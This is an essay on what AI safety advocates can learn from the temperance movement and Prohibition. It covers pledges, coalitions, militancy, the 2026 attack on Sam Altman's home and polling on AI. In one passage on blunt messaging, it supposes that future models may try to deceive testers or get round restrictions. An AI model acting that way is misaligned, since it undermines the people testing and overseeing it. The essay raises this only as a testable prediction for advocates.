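# What AI Safety Advocates Can Learn from the Rise and Repeal of Prohibition

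## The two movements and why they are compared

The American temperance movement campaigned to reduce or end the drinking of alcohol. It began in the 1820s, worked at first by persuasion and later also by law, and in 1919 won an amendment to the US Constitution that banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink nationwide. Americans repealed the amendment in 1933. AI safety advocacy, which is far younger, consists of organised efforts to win public support and legislation for reducing the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some advocates now want a ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on both sides of the AI debate have drawn opposite lessons from the temperance movement.

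"Temperance" refers to the whole campaign against drink, including the large part that involved no law. In lower case, "prohibition" means any legal ban on alcohol, whether in a village or a nation. With a capital, "Prohibition" means the national ban of 1920 to 1933. Supporters of prohibition were "drys" and opponents were "wets". These labels described people's politics and were not a reliable guide to their habits, since a dry congressman might drink and a teetotaller might oppose a ban.

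### From the first pledges to repeal

Americans in the early nineteenth century drank about three times as much alcohol as Americans do today, according to *Going Dry* (2011), a history in *Humanities*, the magazine of the US National Endowment for the Humanities. Consumption peaked around 1830. Frederick Marryat, an English captain, wrote in 1839 that Americans "can fix nothing, without a drink", and that they drank when they met, when they parted, when they closed a bargain, and after winning or losing an election.

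Reformers who blamed drink for domestic violence, crime and ruined families began to organise. Ministers and laymen in Boston founded the American Temperance Society in 1826, and many other groups followed, among them the Washingtonians, a society of reformed drinkers. They relied on moral suasion, using pledges, preaching and example to persuade people to give up drink voluntarily. Several states, starting with Maine in 1851, went further and banned sales, though most of those laws did not last. By then slavery was displacing drink as the country's great moral question, and the Civil War of 1861 to 1865 ended this wave of activity.

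Sources disagree about how well persuasion worked. Liberal Currents' *What Today's Reformers Can Learn From the Temperance Movement* credits it with getting half of all Americans to give up drink and permanently lowering consumption to well below its old level. Humanities describes reformers who were quickly disappointed. Both accounts can be right, because drinking can fall steeply and still leave many drunkards, and a reformer who wants to end drinking altogether will count that as failure.

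After the war the movement relied increasingly on law. Women founded the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) in 1874, and through it many women entered politics for the first time. In 1893 reformers in Oberlin, Ohio, set up the Anti-Saloon League, a single-issue lobby that employed lawyers, statisticians and publicists. The League first promoted "local option" laws, which let a town or county vote on whether to ban the sale of alcohol, and then campaigned for statewide bans. By 1913 nearly half the area of the United States was dry. That figure somewhat overstates the prohibitionists' success, since cities were the hardest places for them to win.

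The First World War gave the League its opportunity. Dry campaigners argued that distillers and brewers wasted grain and coal, and reminded voters that many brewers were German. Congress restricted the liquor trade as a wartime measure and, in December 1917, sent a constitutional amendment to the states. On 16 January 1919, Nebraska became the thirty-sixth state to ratify the Eighteenth Amendment, completing the required three-quarters majority. Later that year Congress passed the Volstead Act, which defined "intoxicating liquor" and set the rules for enforcement. The act was stricter than many supporters of the amendment had expected.

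National Prohibition began in January 1920 and lasted almost fourteen years. On 5 December 1933, after a campaign in which many women took part, the Twenty-first Amendment repealed the Eighteenth, the only constitutional amendment Americans have ever repealed.

### AI safety advocacy in late 2026

AI safety advocates mainly fear loss of control, meaning that companies will build systems more capable than people and nobody will then be able to correct them or switch them off. More immediate dangers add to this fear. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating on the company's scale. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, discussed that announcement alongside a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings.

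Bilge was writing for ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies lawmakers. Other groups, such as PauseAI, organise street protests, and a number of research institutes test models and draft rules. The movement is newer to electoral politics. Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York in which the AI industry made him a top target, launched an organisation in September 2026. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) notes that the most visible resistance comes from people who object to new data centres. Many of them care about their surroundings and have no particular view on superintelligence, so it is unclear how far they belong to the same movement. No single body leads all these people the way the Anti-Saloon League led the drys.

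Their demands run from mild to drastic. Disclosure rules are the mildest, since a company may build what it likes so long as it tells people certain things. For example, California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires makers of "companion chatbots" to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and periodically remind minors that the chatbot is not human. The same week Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from any AI companion that could foreseeably harm them. The Canadian law professor Geist (2026) sees a clear pattern here of lawmakers choosing regulation over prohibition. Neither bill dealt with catastrophic risk, but legislators must also choose between regulation and prohibition there.

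Audits go further than disclosure because an outsider checks whether a company's safety claims are true. Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who may not train or release a powerful model until a public agency approves it, much as a bar may not open without a liquor licence. A pause would stop the training of more powerful systems for a set time, or until developers could meet some safety condition. Congress placed a comparable restriction on distillers in 1917, when it forbade them to use grain for the duration of the war.

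A ban on superintelligence is the most drastic demand. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that take up the idea. The American bill, whose best-known sponsor is Senator Bernie Sanders, has already been criticized as too broad. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems now in use have the traits the bill would outlaw.

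Most Americans share the general worry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Sixty-four per cent said that AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. The result does not seem to depend on one pollster's wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that worded the question differently and finds more negative views than positive in all five.

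However, voters who are concerned about AI do not necessarily treat it as a priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said that AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. Bores's organisation commissioned the poll and presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes the finding easier to believe. Advocates of a worldwide ban also face favourable opinion of AI abroad. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults felt positive about AI than negative.

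### Who draws the comparison, and what for

The most prominent recent version of the comparison comes from the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who gave the 2025 Reith Lectures, the BBC's yearly series on public questions. He delivered the last of the four at Stanford University, in Silicon Valley, on 11 November, according to *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, from Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative. In *Tempering the power of the machine*, a published extract, Bregman ranks temperance with the fights against slavery and for women's rights as a third great moral revolution of the nineteenth century, now largely forgotten. He argues that alcohol was then a social catastrophe, sold without age limits or warning labels by an industry that grew rich on human weakness. Temperance campaigners understood addiction as the loss of the power to choose,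 and they demanded higher taxes, stricter licensing and even total prohibition.

Bregman sees technology companies as the new addiction industry and thinks AI threatens to make their products far harder to resist. He warns Silicon Valley that "you're awakening a dragon", saying that people want more regulation by three to one and that a small group of citizens could set off a mass movement. He reminds the companies that temperance activists once got a constitutional amendment through Congress, and advises anyone who doesn't want to provoke something equally drastic to learn from the past.

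The extract ends with the amendment and does not cover its repeal in 1933. That omission matters a good deal to campaigners who want a model to follow, but it hardly weakens the warning to companies, since a ban that lasts fourteen years can still destroy a business. The analogy also fits some worries about AI better than others. Bregman mentions machines that people cannot control, but the comparison with alcohol rests on products that people find too hard to put down. It therefore fits a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking much better than a system that escapes its makers.

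Elton (2026), in an essay for the online magazine *UnHerd*, accepts the parallel but proposes a different plan. Bregman wants the state to act, for instance through taxes like those on alcohol, but Elton doubts that governments so reliant on AI companies will do so soon. Elton instead proposes a "neo-Temperance" of pledges and changed manners, citing the decline of drinking in Britain, which peaked in 1876. A Royal Commission had declared by 1931 that drunkenness had "gone out of fashion". This evidence is suggestive, but Britain also tightened its licensing laws and raised its alcohol duties in those years, so the pledges cannot explain the whole decline.

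Opponents of AI regulation use the same history as a cautionary tale. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen divides the backers of Prohibition into "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, and "bootleggers", who stood to get rich selling it illegally. He sees a similar mixture behind calls to regulate AI. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for an alliance between moral campaigners who support a regulation and businesses that would profit from it.

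A more common argument is that bans do not work. A column in The American (2026), a magazine published in Rome, describes the failures of Prohibition and predicts that laws keeping under-16s off social media will fail the same way, with hackers in place of the mob. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a similar argument that governments could not enforce a ban on superintelligence, and that it would push research underground or to less trustworthy states. Kotsko replies to such arguments in *Every law is unenforceable* that no law has ever stopped every offence. This seems right as far as it goes. Laws against robbery are worth having although robberies continue, so the existence of speakeasies, the illegal bars of the 1920s, is weak evidence that bans do not work. A ban should be judged by how much it reduces what it forbids and by the harm it causes.

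Effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and many of whom work on AI safety, have asked whether they would have supported Prohibition at the time. The case for it was serious, because drinking shortened lives and exposed wives to violence. Some effective altruists thought they would have preferred taxes or limits on the profit motive. One objected that this preference owes much to later economic theory and to the example of Prohibition itself.

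The two cases also differ in ways that affect all these arguments. Anyone can make alcohol at home from sugar and yeast, whereas training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. A ban on training should therefore be harder to evade, at least until someone finds a way to train with far fewer chips, and the ban itself would give people a reason to look for one. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, copying the model is easier than making alcohol. Temperance speakers could also point to drunkards in the street, while the worst harms that AI safety advocates describe lie in the future, and a society that waited to see them might not be able to recover.

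A single historical case can show that a mechanism exists. Prohibition shows that a well-organised minority can use a wartime emergency to write its programme into the Constitution, that the resulting law can be stricter than its own supporters expected, and that resentment of such a victory can help to undo it. AI campaigners therefore have reason to check whether the same conditions hold for them. But one failed ban cannot show how often bans fail, particularly when people remember it because it failed so spectacularly. Even this case might easily have gone differently. According to Humanities, Prohibition would probably never have come about if the United States had stayed out of the First World War. Estimating the odds would require a long list of bans, including successful ones that few people think about, such as the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol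 of 1987.

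## Persuasion, school lessons and militancy

### The pledge

The American Temperance Society aimed its message at people who drank moderately or not at all. Its leaders, many of them Protestant ministers, thought confirmed drunkards were mostly beyond help, and hoped to keep everyone else sober until the drunkards had died. Travelling agents spoke in churches about the damage that spirits did and invited audiences to form local chapters. Members signed a pledge, which at first covered only distilled spirits. Each chapter kept the list of names, handed out tracts, and told the national office how many people had signed and how many shopkeepers had stopped selling rum. The pledge was public, so members who went back to drinking had to face their neighbours. By the mid-1830s the society counted about 8,000 chapters and more than 1.25 million members.

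The Washingtonians tried to reform drinkers whom the ministers had given up on. Six drinkers in a Baltimore tavern started the group in 1840. At its meetings, reformed drinkers described what drink had done to them and then asked others to sign a pledge to stop drinking. Abraham Lincoln praised this approach in an 1842 speech to the Washingtonians of Springfield, Illinois, arguing that denouncing drinkers only drove them away. The movement claimed several hundred thousand pledges, but it had little organisation beyond its meetings and mostly collapsed within the decade. Its method survived, and Liberal Currents regards Alcoholics Anonymous, which began in 1935, as a direct descendant.

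The historian W. J. Rorabaugh estimated in *The Alcoholic Republic* (1979) that Americans aged fifteen and over drank an average of 7.1 US gallons (about 27 litres) of pure alcohol a year in 1830, 3.1 gallons in 1840 and 1.8 in 1845. The fall was very large, but its exact timing is uncertain because the federal government collected no tax on spirits between 1817 and 1862, so Rorabaugh had to work from incomplete production figures.

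The pledges themselves explain perhaps a quarter of the fall in drinking between 1830 and 1840, and probably less, since many of the society's members had drunk little to begin with. In 1835 members made up roughly one in seven Americans over fifteen. If all of them had been average drinkers and had stopped completely, consumption would have dropped by about 15%, but it dropped by 56%. The campaign also worked indirectly. Employers stopped handing out rum to their workers, and in 1832 the US Army replaced its whisky ration with coffee and sugar. Other changes reduced drinking too. New canals let western farmers sell corn as grain that they had previously had to distil, coffee became cheaper, and the depression after 1837 left people with less to spend. Nobody has managed to separate these causes cleanly. Persuasion clearly mattered, but the 1830s don't show that pledges alone can halve the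 use of something.

### Why reformers turned to law

A pledge bound only the person who signed it, and many signers relapsed. John Gough, the most famous of the reformed drunkards on the lecture circuit, went missing in New York in 1845 and turned up drunk about a week later. Reformers increasingly concluded that taverns were making new drunkards faster than reformers could rescue them one at a time.

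Immigration added to their frustration. More than four million people, many of them Irish or German, arrived between 1840 and 1860, and the Protestant churches that had spread the pledge had little influence over most of them. Immigrants could be persuaded by the right person. Father Theobald Mathew, an Irish Catholic priest, toured the United States from 1849 to 1851 and gave the pledge to hundreds of thousands. Still, many native-born reformers found it easier to think of immigrants as a problem for the police.

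In 1838 Massachusetts banned the sale of spirits in quantities under fifteen gallons, which in practice meant that only the rich could buy them. One showman got round the law by charging people to look at a striped pig and giving each of them a free drink. The legislature repealed the law in 1840. Maine went much further in 1851 with a law that Neal Dow, the mayor of Portland, had drafted and pushed through. It allowed alcohol only for medicinal and industrial purposes, and officers could search for liquor and destroy it.

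About a dozen states and territories passed similar laws by 1855. Judges in New York and Indiana then struck down their states' laws, and other legislatures repealed theirs or let them lapse. In Portland, a crowd gathered in June 1855 after hearing that Dow had liquor stored in the city hall. He had bought it for legal medicinal sale, but without following his own law's procedure. Militiamen fired on the crowd and killed a man. Maine repealed its law the next year, though it passed another in 1858.

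These laws failed partly because many people who approved of sobriety did not approve of compulsion. An 1854 print reproduced in a Liberal Currents essay expresses this view in its title, *Temperance, but No Maine Law*. The essay argues that changes people choose for themselves generally last longer than changes forced on them. The 1850s fit that claim well, since drinking stayed far below its 1830 level after the bans ended. They don't prove it, because persuasion had already reduced drinking so much that the bans had little left to reduce.

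The saloon trade grew quickly after the Civil War. *Information Networks and Collective Action* (García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim, 2022) reports that the number of liquor dealers registered for federal tax rose from 80,000 in 1864 to 200,000 in 1873, while the population grew by only about a quarter. These figures somewhat exaggerate the increase because the federal government could not collect taxes across most of the Confederacy in 1864, but a reformer in a Midwestern town could still see new saloons opening every year. Some states, such as Ohio, responded with civil-damage laws, which let the victims of a drunkard sue whoever had sold the drink. Legislators meant these laws as a substitute for prohibition, and the paper suggests that drinking may have increased as a result.

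### What children learned about alcohol

The WCTU combined persuasion with compulsion by campaigning for laws that required schools to teach "scientific temperance". Mary Hunt, a former teacher, ran the campaign and lobbied state legislatures. Vermont passed the first such law in 1882, and by the early 1900s every state had one. Hunt also controlled what the lessons contained. Publishers wanted her endorsement, and to get it they had to present alcohol as a poison and give the subject a set share of the book, a quarter of it in the lower grades.

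Many of the books made claims well beyond the evidence. Some taught children that alcohol burned away the lining of the throat, or that any drink was likely to end in ruin. In 1893 a group of scholars, clergymen and businessmen formed the Committee of Fifty to study the liquor question without taking sides. One of its members, the chemist Wilbur Atwater, measured the heat given off by volunteers in a sealed chamber and found that the body burns moderate amounts of alcohol for energy, much as it burns sugar or fat. The textbooks had denied this. In 1903 the committee's physiologists called the school programme "neither scientific, nor temperate, nor instructive". Hunt published a long rebuttal, and the laws stayed in force.

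In the short run, exaggeration seems to have done the drys very little harm. The children who sat through these lessons were of voting age by the 1910s, when the country went dry. It is hard to say how much the lessons contributed, but they did not prevent victory. However, the movement made opponents of scientists who agreed that heavy drinking was a serious problem and who might have helped design rules to reduce it.

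Temperance propaganda did longer-lasting harm after repeal, when researchers who wanted to be taken seriously avoided anything that sounded like it. Drys had long warned that drinking by parents damaged their children. In 1942 Howard Haggard and E. M. Jellinek, the leading alcohol researchers at Yale, wrote that no acceptable evidence supported this. Doctors in the United States did not describe foetal alcohol syndrome until 1973. The drys had been at least partly right about one of the worst harms of alcohol, but they had mixed this warning with so many bad ones that the next generation dismissed it too.

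### The Women's Crusade

In December 1873 Dio Lewis, a travelling health lecturer, gave a talk on temperance in Fredonia, New York, and women in the audience went to the town's saloons to pray and sing until the owners agreed to close. Over the next seven months the movement spread to hundreds of towns. García-Jimeno and colleagues put the number of women who took part at almost 150,000, across 29 states, at a time when women could vote only in Wyoming and Utah. Some groups only held meetings. Others petitioned saloon owners, and in 464 towns women marched, often occupying a bar for days.

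Neighbouring towns are alike in many ways, so two of them might march in the same month because both had new saloons, without either copying the other. To test whether the protest spread from town to town, the economists matched records of protest in 802 towns with 471 railway accidents during the campaign. They assumed that each accident cut the nearby lines for a week. A derailment has nothing to do with how much the men of a town drink, but it does stop newspapers and visiting speakers. If protests spread by rail, a march should have less effect on neighbouring towns while the line is broken.

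The study found that during the fastest phase of the campaign, one more protest in a neighbouring town linked by rail raised the probability of a protest within ten days about sixfold. News by telegraph had a larger effect. After a nearby protest, towns with both a railway and a telegraph were 10 percentage points more likely to act within two weeks than towns with only one of them. Eliza Stewart, one of the leaders, recalled wiring the crusaders of Bucyrus, Ohio, that she could not come, receiving a reply begging her to, and catching a train within the hour.

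The sixfold figure needs care because the chance of a protest in any given town over any ten days was very small. The study also does not show whether marching worked, since it has no record of which saloons closed. Historians think most of the saloons that did close reopened soon afterward. In Ohio, where the crusade was strongest, the Democrats, who opposed temperance laws, made large gains in the 1874 elections, possibly because men were voting against the marchers. The lasting result was the WCTU, which grew out of the crusade.

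News of a protest now spreads faster than it did by telegraph, but AI campaigners lack the target that the crusaders had in every town. A woman who read about Fredonia could walk to a saloon in her own town the next morning. The companies training the most powerful models are concentrated in a few cities, which may be one reason opposition to data centres has spread across the country while protests against superintelligence have stayed small.

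### Carry Nation and the radical flank

Kansas had banned alcohol in 1881, but saloons still operated openly and officials took their money. Carry Nation, a WCTU member whose first husband had died of alcoholism, decided that an illegal bar had no right to legal protection. In June 1900 she wrecked several bars in Kiowa with stones and bricks, and she later became famous for using a hatchet. Police arrested her about thirty times over the following decade. She paid her fines partly by giving lectures and selling miniature hatchets.

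Some members of the WCTU admired Nation, and others wanted nothing to do with her. Early in 1901, while newspapers were widely covering her raids, the Kansas legislature strengthened its liquor law. Her raids may have contributed, but thousands of respectable drys in Kansas had also been asking for better enforcement for years.

Militants can help or harm the moderates in their movement, which sociologists call the "radical flank effect". Herbert Haines coined the term in a 1984 study, which found that donations to moderate Black civil rights organisations rose as more radical groups became prominent. Militants can make moderates seem more reasonable to deal with, but they can also make the whole movement look dangerous.

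Later research supports both possibilities. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran online experiments in which 2,772 people read about fictional factions in the animal rights and climate movements. Support for the moderate faction increased when another faction used radical tactics, because the moderates looked milder by comparison. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and found that peaceful protests moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 mass nonviolent campaigns around the world and found that armed groups fighting for the same cause tended to reduce participation, which made success less likely.

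These results conflict less than they seem to. Readers in the experiments knew exactly which faction had done what, but real voters often don't. Militants help moderates only if the public can tell the two apart, and a movement most people have barely heard of cannot count on that.

### Moral conviction about AI

A temperance campaigner who had taken the total pledge thought that even one glass was wrong, however little harm it did. Some opponents of AI now seem to think similarly. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper whose first author is the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, investigated this in four studies. The first analysed nearly 70,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found moral language about AI at levels comparable to those for genetically modified food and vaccines.

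In the next studies, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, such as art, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said that they would still object if the benefits outweighed the harms, that a little was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere. Psychologists treat these answers as signs of a moral conviction rather than a judgement about benefits and harms. In the last study, the researchers gave some participants a task 75 and 573 days later in which using AI would have helped them. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moral opposition.

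The behavioural result is stronger evidence than the survey answers, because it is easy to tell a survey that nothing would change your mind. The surveys asked about everyday products, so people who want rules on superintelligence may not hold their views in this way. But the findings suggest that a broad movement would recruit people with moral convictions, who will campaign for decades, as the drys did, but make poor negotiators. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, an essay for a general audience, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) worries about the effect on policy. A reader pointed out that her studies did not test whether AI companies are any more willing to negotiate.

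Moral conviction can also produce pledges. Elton proposes a "neo-temperance" modelled on Preston, in northern England, where Joseph Livesey and six other men signed a pledge of total abstinence in 1832. Its best current example is Smartphone Free Childhood, a British campaign in which more than 300,000 parents have promised to keep smartphones from their children until 14 and social media until 16. The promise works because parents make it together, which spares a child the loneliness of being the only one without a phone.

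Pledges of this kind suit products that harm their users. They would do little about a dangerous model, because a company can train one whether or not a few million people refuse to use its chatbot. The developers are the ones whose abstinence would matter. In March 2026 protesters in San Francisco in effect asked them for a pledge that each chief executive would pause if all the others did. This has the same structure as the parents' agreement, but with only a handful of signatories, each with billions of dollars to gain by breaking it.

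### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas outside the company's headquarters. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

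The suspect had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, the protest group. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the suspect's involvement in unusual detail. He had written 34 messages in two years, moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous, and he had never held a role or attended an event. A moderator started deleting his messages after the attack, then stopped because investigators might need them. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, also condemned the attack within hours.

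A second group had a harder time distancing itself from violence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, expelled two activists who wanted to break the law in nonviolent protest. The two founded Stop AI in 2024. In November 2025, callers told police that one of them was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had allegedly assaulted a colleague before that, during an argument in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year. The man now accused of attacking Altman's home joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and he stopped posting.

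Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said that people who want to regulate technology should not be lumped together with people who want to destroy it, and that ignoring peaceful critics can itself feed extremism. Both mechanisms are plausible, and one attack by a man who may have been psychotic is not enough evidence to choose between them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* offers the climate movement as a better test, since its activists have also spoken for decades about the end of civilisation and very few people have attacked oil executives.

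That is reassuring, but anger at AI has other sources. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* mentions a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councilman after a vote on a data centre, whose attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Transformer found that many people on Instagram and Reddit with no link to AI safety applauded the attack on Altman. A campaign group can ban a forum member but can't control strangers who like the idea of hurting a billionaire, so it is risky for moderates to hope that a radical flank will help them.

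The groups seem to understand this. The Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted ways with him within about two weeks, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. The center's response was stricter than the WCTU's treatment of Carry Nation ever was.

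### How bluntly to speak

The starkest message in AI safety is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and they mean the title literally. After many years of writing mainly for specialists, they are now writing for the general public.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks the rest of the field should be as direct. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) divides campaigning into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action, and claims that persuasion is the easy step because people already care about staying alive. Most politicians have never heard the argument. Experts had warned ControlAI that lawmakers would not listen to talk of extinction, but in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers,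 and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation.

One critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, on the list. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Another objection seems stronger. Signing a statement is easy for a politician, but a law that stops companies from earning large sums will meet organised resistance, and supporters who were never really persuaded may not hold out. The drys had supporters like this, since some legislators who voted for prohibition had no intention of giving up drink. So Alfour has shown that politicians will hear the word "extinction" without dismissing the speaker, and the cautious experts were wrong about that.

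The writer Anton Leicht argues for caution because a clumsy popular campaign could damage what Leicht sees as the movement's best assets, its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Scientific temperance gives some support to the worry about experts. But Mary Hunt's mistake was to claim more than the evidence showed, and campaigners can speak bluntly without doing that. They can say plainly that superintelligence might kill everyone, and say how likely this seems and why.

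Caution can even be the less honest choice. A group that fears extinction but talks only about smaller harms, because they poll better, will be tempted to exaggerate those harms. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, and one critic accused it of cherry-picking statistics to make deepfakes look worse than they are. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading but is glad to have moved on from such issues.

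Atwater could test the textbooks' claims in a sealed chamber, but nobody can safely test the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that superintelligence would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the argument has no standard version to answer. They run a company that builds tools for automating work, so they have a commercial interest in rejecting the argument. Advocates could still meet the complaint by stating in advance what they expect to see in the next generation of models, such as attempts to deceive testers or get round restrictions, and what would make them less worried.

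## Building a coalition, and what allies cost

Committed drys were probably never a majority of Americans, so they needed help from people who cared mainly about other things. The two largest dry organisations sought that help in opposite ways. The WCTU took up its allies' causes, while the Anti-Saloon League asked only that its allies agree with it about liquor.

### Frances Willard's "Do Everything" policy

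Frances Willard, a former college dean, was president of the WCTU from 1879 until she died in 1898. Her "Do Everything" policy encouraged branches to work on any reform that would make homes safer. By 1896, 25 of the national organisation's 39 departments worked on issues other than drink, such as kindergartens, prisons or the age of consent. Patheos' *The Lost Social Justice Ethic of the Temperance Movement* gives the example of Marie Brehm, president of the Illinois branch, who lobbied Congress for a federal Department of Education about eighty years before Congress created one.

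Willard's most important addition was votes for women. Many churchgoing women of the 1870s thought it improper to demand equal rights, so she asked for the ballot as "home protection". A wife who had little power to stop her husband drinking his wages could use a vote to help close the saloon. Willard also courted organised labour by backing the eight-hour day and working with the Knights of Labor, the largest labour organisation of the 1880s, which refused to admit liquor sellers. Eventually she was telling members that poverty caused drinking as well as resulting from it, which must have been hard to hear for people who had spent years blaming poverty on drink.

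Membership rose from about 23,000 in 1881 to 138,000 in 1891, but each new cause also gave some members a reason to leave. Willard aligned the union with the small Prohibition Party, and in 1889 Republican members led by J. Ellen Foster, an Iowa lawyer, walked out and founded a rival organization. Willard also compromised morally to keep white Southern women in the union. In 1890 she told an interviewer that drunken Black men menaced women and children across the South. The journalist Ida B. Wells, who was campaigning against lynching, had the interview reprinted in Britain as evidence that Willard was excusing lynchers.

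Willard's successor cut the programme back towards temperance and suffrage. The union kept growing and had about 345,000 members in 1921, so the broad programme can't have been essential to recruitment. It may, however, have built the network that later members joined.

### The Anti-Saloon League's single demand

The Anti-Saloon League worked through existing congregations. On appointed Sundays, a League speaker spoke from the pulpit and passed round cards on which churchgoers pledged a small monthly donation. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* describes a non-partisan organization with branches nationwide, allied with the WCTU. According to The Washington Times' *Anti-Saloon League*, its support came mostly from Methodists, Baptists, Disciples of Christ and Congregationalists, and its leaders cared how a legislator voted, not whether he drank.

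Mississippi shows what the League gained by keeping quiet about other subjects. In January 1918 it became the first state to ratify the Eighteenth Amendment. Two years later its legislature rejected the Nineteenth, which gave women the vote, and the state did not ratify it until 1984. If the League had adopted Willard's programme, it would have been asking that legislature to accept both.

Each ally had its own reason to want the saloons closed. Progressives, the reformers who wanted government to tackle the problems of an industrial society, saw prohibition as one more way to improve people's lives. The historian Lisa McGirr, interviewed by Carnegie Council (2019), groups the Eighteenth Amendment with those that created the income tax and the direct election of senators. Suffragists had long been tied to temperance, and Susan B. Anthony was an organiser for a women's temperance society before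 she led the campaign for the vote. *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle*, edited by Boudreaux and Meiners, notes that the alcohol industry opposed women's suffrage because it expected women to vote for restrictions. That gave suffragists another reason to oppose the industry.

Employers wanted sober workers, especially after states began passing laws in the 1910s that made companies pay for workplace accidents. Some gave generously to the League, and John D. Rockefeller and his son, both Baptists and teetotallers, were among its largest donors.

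Southern Democrats distrusted federal power, which made them unlikely supporters of a federal ban. But McGirr points out that the South led the way in passing state prohibition laws. Many white Southerners wanted to keep liquor from Black men in particular. Georgia went dry in 1907, a year after white mobs murdered Black residents of Atlanta. White newspapers had helped provoke that riot with stories of assaults by Black men who drank in saloons. Richmond Hobson of Alabama, who championed the amendment in the House of Representatives, told Congress in 1914 that alcohol turned Black men into brutes and did the same to white men, only more slowly.

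Nativists, who wanted to protect the position of native-born Protestants, objected mainly to the people in the saloons. About 20 million immigrants arrived between 1880 and 1920, many of them Catholics from countries where beer or wine was part of ordinary life. McGirr argues that this wave led people in the movement, who had once pledged to stop drinking themselves, to campaign to control the drinking of others.

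### What the nativists cost

In the short run, hostility to immigrants helped the drys. During the First World War John Strange, a dry politician in Wisconsin, called Milwaukee's big breweries the worst of the country's German enemies. Campaigners also made up numbers. McGirr cites a claim by the Indiana WCTU that foreigners committed 75% of liquor offences. When the social scientist Edith Abbott studied the records at the end of the 1920s, she found that immigrants were less likely than native-born Americans to be arrested, both for liquor offences and for other crimes.

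The Ku Klux Klan was the worst of the allies. William Simmons had revived it in Georgia in 1915, and it grew quickly after 1920, partly by promising to enforce the liquor laws where the police would not. *Racism Runs Dry* (Garb, 2017), a review of McGirr's book *The War on Alcohol*, reports that Simmons hired a publicity firm that had raised funds for the League and used its contacts among ministers to recruit. In Williamson County, Illinois, Klansmen raided the homes of immigrants in the name of Prohibition. They burned a cross outside the Catholic church in Herrin 17 times, and by 1930 more than 3,000 people from immigrant families had left the county, according to the Catholic Herald. In Colorado Springs, Klansmen used raids on their competitors to take over the bootlegging trade.

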